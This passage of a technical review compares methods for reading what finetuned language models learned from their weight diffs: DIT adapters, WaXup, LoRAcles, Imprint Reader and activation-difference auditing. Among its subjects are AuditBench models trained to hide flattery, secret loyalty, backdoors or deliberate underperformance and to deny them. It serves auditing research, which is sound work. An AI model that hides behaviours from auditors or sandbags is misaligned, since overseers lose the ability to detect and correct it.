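Each adapter kept the question from its own training. A hidden-topic model with the news adapter was therefore asked for a headline, and o4-mini turned its answer into a topic. In the other direction, o4-mini turned topics into headlines. The average similarity scores were:

| Base model | Method | Hidden-topic models | News-story models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Topic adapter | 4.76 | 1.25 |
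| Qwen3-4B | News adapter | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | Base Question | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-4B | Topic adapter | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Gemma3-4B | News adapter | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Gemma3-4B | Base Question | 1.12 | 1.00 |

On hidden topics, the news adapter did about as badly as no adapter. The topic adapter did slightly better than no adapter on Qwen3-4B's news-story models, where 16 of its 100 answers scored above 1. Seven of those got a 3, the grade for a similar theme, and one got a 4. The topic adapter may have picked up the general subject of a few stories, but some matches would happen by chance, and the paper has no test with shuffled answers to show how many.

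The swap is a severe test because it changes what the model learned, the question, and the form of the answer all at once. A gentler test would apply the news adapter to models finetuned on, say, 100 encyclopedia articles about one invented person. Goel and colleagues don't report any intermediate tests, so we don't know how much the finetuning data can differ from news stories before the adapter stops working.

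### Changing how the finetune was made

The topic adapter did much better on models that still had hidden topics but were finetuned differently. Although it was trained only on rank-1 weight diffs, it averaged at least 4.5 on every higher rank up to 64, on both base models. On finetunes that changed all of the model's weights, it scored 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B. 20 Questions with the secret code scored 4.53 on those Qwen3-4B models, so they had learned their topics and the low score was due to the adapter. The adapter also named topics hidden behind an invisible character instead of a number code. There are no matching tests for the news adapter.

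Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) studied this kind of change more closely in *WaXup* and called the original method fragile. They trained adapters on models finetuned for 987 language tasks, such as translating Gujarati into Marathi, and tested them on new finetunes for 90 of the same tasks. Scores fell when the test models were finetuned with a different learning rate or number of passes through the data, even though the adapters had seen every correct answer in training.

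Their remedy is to make extra training models by averaging existing ones. For two finetunes with weights $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, they compute

$$\tilde{\theta} = \lambda\,\theta_i + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_j$$

with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and train the adapter to describe both. This costs no further finetuning and makes memorizing individual models harder. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models that hide bad behaviours, the share of correct self-reports rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 20%. But averaging only recombines what the existing finetunes have learned. An adapter trained on mixtures of news-story models would still have seen nothing but news.

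### Why the adapters don't transfer

Goel and colleagues blame the training data, which they consider too small and too uniform. The news adapter was trained to answer only one question about one kind of finetune. They hypothesize that training on more varied finetunes and questions would help. As evidence, they note that the topic adapter got better at unfamiliar triggers as they added training models, but handling new triggers is a much smaller step than going from topics to headlines.

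They also want a design that can consult the model both with and without its weight diff, because the current one loses the original model and may disturb the diff. Their third suggestion is to let the model reason at length before it answers, probably through reinforcement learning.

Commenting on Goel and colleagues' online summary of the paper, a reader guessed that the adapter makes the model first recall the learned concept and then name it directly. One of the authors replied that this was close to their own intuition. If it is right, the news adapter has learned something like starting the story the model would tell and compressing it into a headline. That would not work on a hidden-topic model, which has no such story to compress.

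Another failure fits this explanation. The researchers trained adapters to report a hidden-topic model's secret code instead of its topic, and the adapters got 0 out of 500 right across five base models. (Random guessing would get 0.5 right on average.) The model checks its input for the code but never has to produce it. Goel and colleagues compare the task to finding an input that makes a program print "yes" when the program stores only a scrambled version of the password. Listing what the program can print is much easier. The news-story task is more like this easier one, because finetuning trained each model to output the event.

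In the same summary, Goel and colleagues warn that the adapter's answers come without "any certification of correctness". The model may hallucinate or, more speculatively, deceive. An auditor can check a headline predicted for a news-story model by asking that model for a story. A report about a rare behaviour or an obscure fact is harder to check, so it is safer to treat the adapter's answers as hypotheses.

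### Larger models and more varied training

Shenoy and colleagues tested much of this diagnosis. Their main adapters run on Llama-3.3-70B, and their training models cover eight categories of behaviour, including odd habits, backdoors, harmful roleplay and deliberate underperformance. They also added a second training stage, in which the adapter describes models it has not yet seen, a judge grades the descriptions from 1 to 10, and further training makes the better descriptions more probable than the worse ones.

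The result carried over to new kinds of finetune. The models in AuditBench have behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and were also trained not to confess to them. With ten guesses per model, an investigating agent using the adapter found the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. The adapter also helped with nine models trained to obey harmful requests in cipher, leading to a correct description of seven of them in at least one of several runs. Its reports included the models' compliance with harmful requests but never the cipher, which again suggests that effects are easier to report than the conditions that trigger them.

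Training on more varied behaviours helped, but less than Goel and colleagues hoped. On Qwen3-14B, going from one category of training behaviour to seven raised the rate of correct reports on held-out models of the same kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. Shenoy and colleagues found that the size of the base model mattered most, so the news adapter may do poorly partly because its base models have only four billion weights.

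However, these adapters describe behaviours and never had to state a fact. A tendency to flatter can show up in almost any conversation and can be described in a few words, while a report of a boat race has to get the event, the city and the occasion right. Success at describing behaviours is therefore only weak evidence that the same training would work for facts.

*LoRAcles* comes closer to factual content, because its interpreter learns to answer questions about the pretraining documents behind each training LoRA. This training data is easier to produce, since nobody has to invent thousands of behaviours first. Performance rose smoothly with the number of LoRAs, up to 100,000. The interpreter also takes the LoRA's weights as an input. According to Boëlle and colleagues, it breaks the weight diff into components and inserts them into the activations of a language model trained to read them.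 This leaves the interpreter's own weights unchanged, so the diff cannot interfere with them as it might in DIT. LoRAcles are the first tool with non-trivial success at stating triggers, at least those defined by meaning. They are still prone to hallucination, and they report only the most prominent changes, which limits their use beyond narrow finetunes.

### Imprint Reader: a direct test on facts

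*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) contains the closest later test of factual readout. It criticizes earlier methods, including DIT, for working only in narrow, purpose-built domains and for readily making up descriptions of updates that contain no information. The first criticism applies to the news adapter. The second plausibly does too, since the adapter's training never included a model without a headline, but the paper doesn't test this.

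They describe their design as the reverse of DIT. They train one complete model, the Reader, and add each frozen weight diff to it, whereas DIT adds an adapter to each finetuned model. But Goel and colleagues had already shown that the two arrangements give the same network. The design differs from DIT in that training adjusts all of the Reader's weights rather than a rank-16 LoRA, and the training data are broader and include empty cases.

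The facts come from eight question sets in science, reasoning and general knowledge. A language model extracted single propositions from them and wrote eight versions of a question and answer for each. Chen and colleagues finetuned a copy of Qwen3-14B on each fact and kept only the facts that the model could answer questions about after finetuning but not before. A failed readout therefore can't be due to a finetune that never learned its fact. The behaviours went through a similar screen. This left 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours for training, and 100 of each for testing.

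The Reader's prompts come from a pool of 224 and contain no hint of the content. Formally, the prompt $m$ and the learned target $k$ must have zero mutual information, $I(m;k)=0$. DIT's fixed question also meets this condition, although it reveals that the answer is a headline.

Each training batch has 64 cases: 24 facts, 24 behaviours and 16 controls. The weight diff is zero in half of the controls and random noise in the other half. The correct answer to both is that there is nothing to report. The training losses on the controls fell quickly, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often the finished Reader abstains when it should. Noise may also be easy to recognize. A harder control would be a real finetune that taught the model nothing new.

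For the test, the Reader produced 100 answers about each held-out weight diff, at temperature 0.6. Pass@100 is the share of weight diffs for which at least one of the 100 answers was correct:

$$\text{Pass@100} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1 \le j \le 100} s_{ij} \ge 0.8\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of weight diffs, and $s_{ij}$ is the judge's score (0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1) for answer $j$ about diff $i$. The bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result was 2% for facts and 16% for behaviours.

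This is a generous way to count. If each answer has an independent chance $p$ of being right, at least one of 100 is right with probability $1-(1-p)^{100}$, which is 63% at $p = 1\%$. A single answer from the Reader is therefore right less than 2% of the time, and a user would not know which of the 100 to believe.

The weight diffs give the Reader some information. Chen and colleagues measured the probability the Reader assigned to the correct description with the matching diff and with a diff for another item of the same type. Averaged over facts and behaviours, the matching diff lowered the loss by 0.1255 per token, which makes a 20-token description about 12 times as probable. This improvement is far too small for the Reader to write the correct description reliably by itself.

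### Why 2% and 4.22 are not comparable

It is tempting to read the 2% as a refutation of the news adapter's 4.22 out of 5. The two tests differ in nearly everything:

| | News adapter | Imprint Reader, facts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-4B or Gemma3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
| Data behind each weight diff | 100 stories about one event | 8 versions of one question and answer |
| Target | A headline | A fact with all necessary qualifiers |
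| Training diffs | 8,760, all news | 17,184, half facts and half behaviours, plus controls |
| Question | Always the same, asks for a headline | One of 224 prompts |
| Answers per diff | 1 | 100 |
| Score | Average grade, with partial credit | Share with at least one complete answer |

The judges also differ in strictness. Goel's judge gave the dragon boat answer a 5, although the answer leaves out the summer celebration and adds a crowd of 10,000. Chen's judge requires every necessary qualifier and marks down unsupported additions that change the meaning, so it might well have failed that answer.

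How the models learned probably matters even more. A news-story model learns to tell its event whenever someone asks for a news story, while a model finetuned on a fact learns to answer one particular question. To state the fact without being asked that question, the Reader has to recover the question too, which resembles the secret-code task that DIT failed completely. The Reader may have done better on behaviours because they appear in response to many different requests. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation. If it is correct, DIT would score low on their facts, and the Reader would do much better on news-story models.

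### Comparing the models without an interpreter

Some methods avoid training an interpreter and compare the original and finetuned models directly. Minder and colleagues run both on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position $j$ they average the difference:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left(h^{\text{finetuned}}_j - h^{\text{original}}_j\right)$$

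They then find the words that $\bar{\delta}_j$ makes most likely, or add a multiple of it to the finetuned model's activations and have the model generate text. For a model finetuned on false baking advice, the first method produces words such as "Culinary". Under the second, the model starts writing about cake when asked for a joke.

An agent built on GPT-5 tried to work out what 33 finetunes had learned, using these clues and five queries to the models. It got at least the broad subject right for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 queries and no clues. The specifics were harder, and only 30% of its descriptions scored 4 or more out of 5, compared with 1% without the clues. Twenty of these finetunes taught a set of false facts about one subject, and naming the subject was enough for a grade of 2.

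This approach doesn't require training thousands of models, and it keeps the original model available for comparison. On a news-story model, it would probably turn up Vancouver and boats. The agent would then have to combine them into the right sentence, which the DIT-adapter learned to do from 8,760 examples.

Other researchers compare outputs instead of activations. Minder and colleagues mention work from 2025 by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, who exaggerate the change in the scores the model gives to possible next tokens:

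$$z = z_{\text{finetuned}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{finetuned}} - z_{\text{original}})$$

A positive $\alpha$ further raises the probability of tokens that finetuning made more likely, which brings out behaviours that would otherwise be rare. This adds little for a model finetuned on a news story, since it already outputs the story when prompted. The method would be more useful for a model whose training produced only a weak tendency.

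### Are narrow finetunes an easy case?

Such simple comparisons may succeed partly because of how these models were finetuned. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training document is about the same subject, a model can lower its loss by favoring that subject even on unrelated text. Removing this bias made the finetuned models worse at predicting their own training documents and, in two of three cases, better at predicting other text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

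They then mixed between 4,000 and 80,000 documents of general web text into the 40,000 finetuning documents about the false facts. Even the smallest amount weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts, the agents no longer averaged above 2 in any setting. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces at the smallest amount but also learned the facts less well. Mixing reduced learning much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma3 1B, so a model can keep most of what it was taught even when most of the traces are gone.

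The news-story models are easy cases because their finetuning data contains no unrelated text. The news adapter might still work on models finetuned on mixed data, since a trained adapter may use signals that an average over random text misses. Shenoy and colleagues deliberately included training models for which only 6–15% of the finetuning examples showed the behaviour. A headline experiment could do the same by adding 100 unrelated texts to each set of 100 stories, then testing both the existing adapter and one retrained on the mixed models. At the prices Goel and colleagues report, finetuning all 8,860 models on twice as much text would cost less than $40 per base model.
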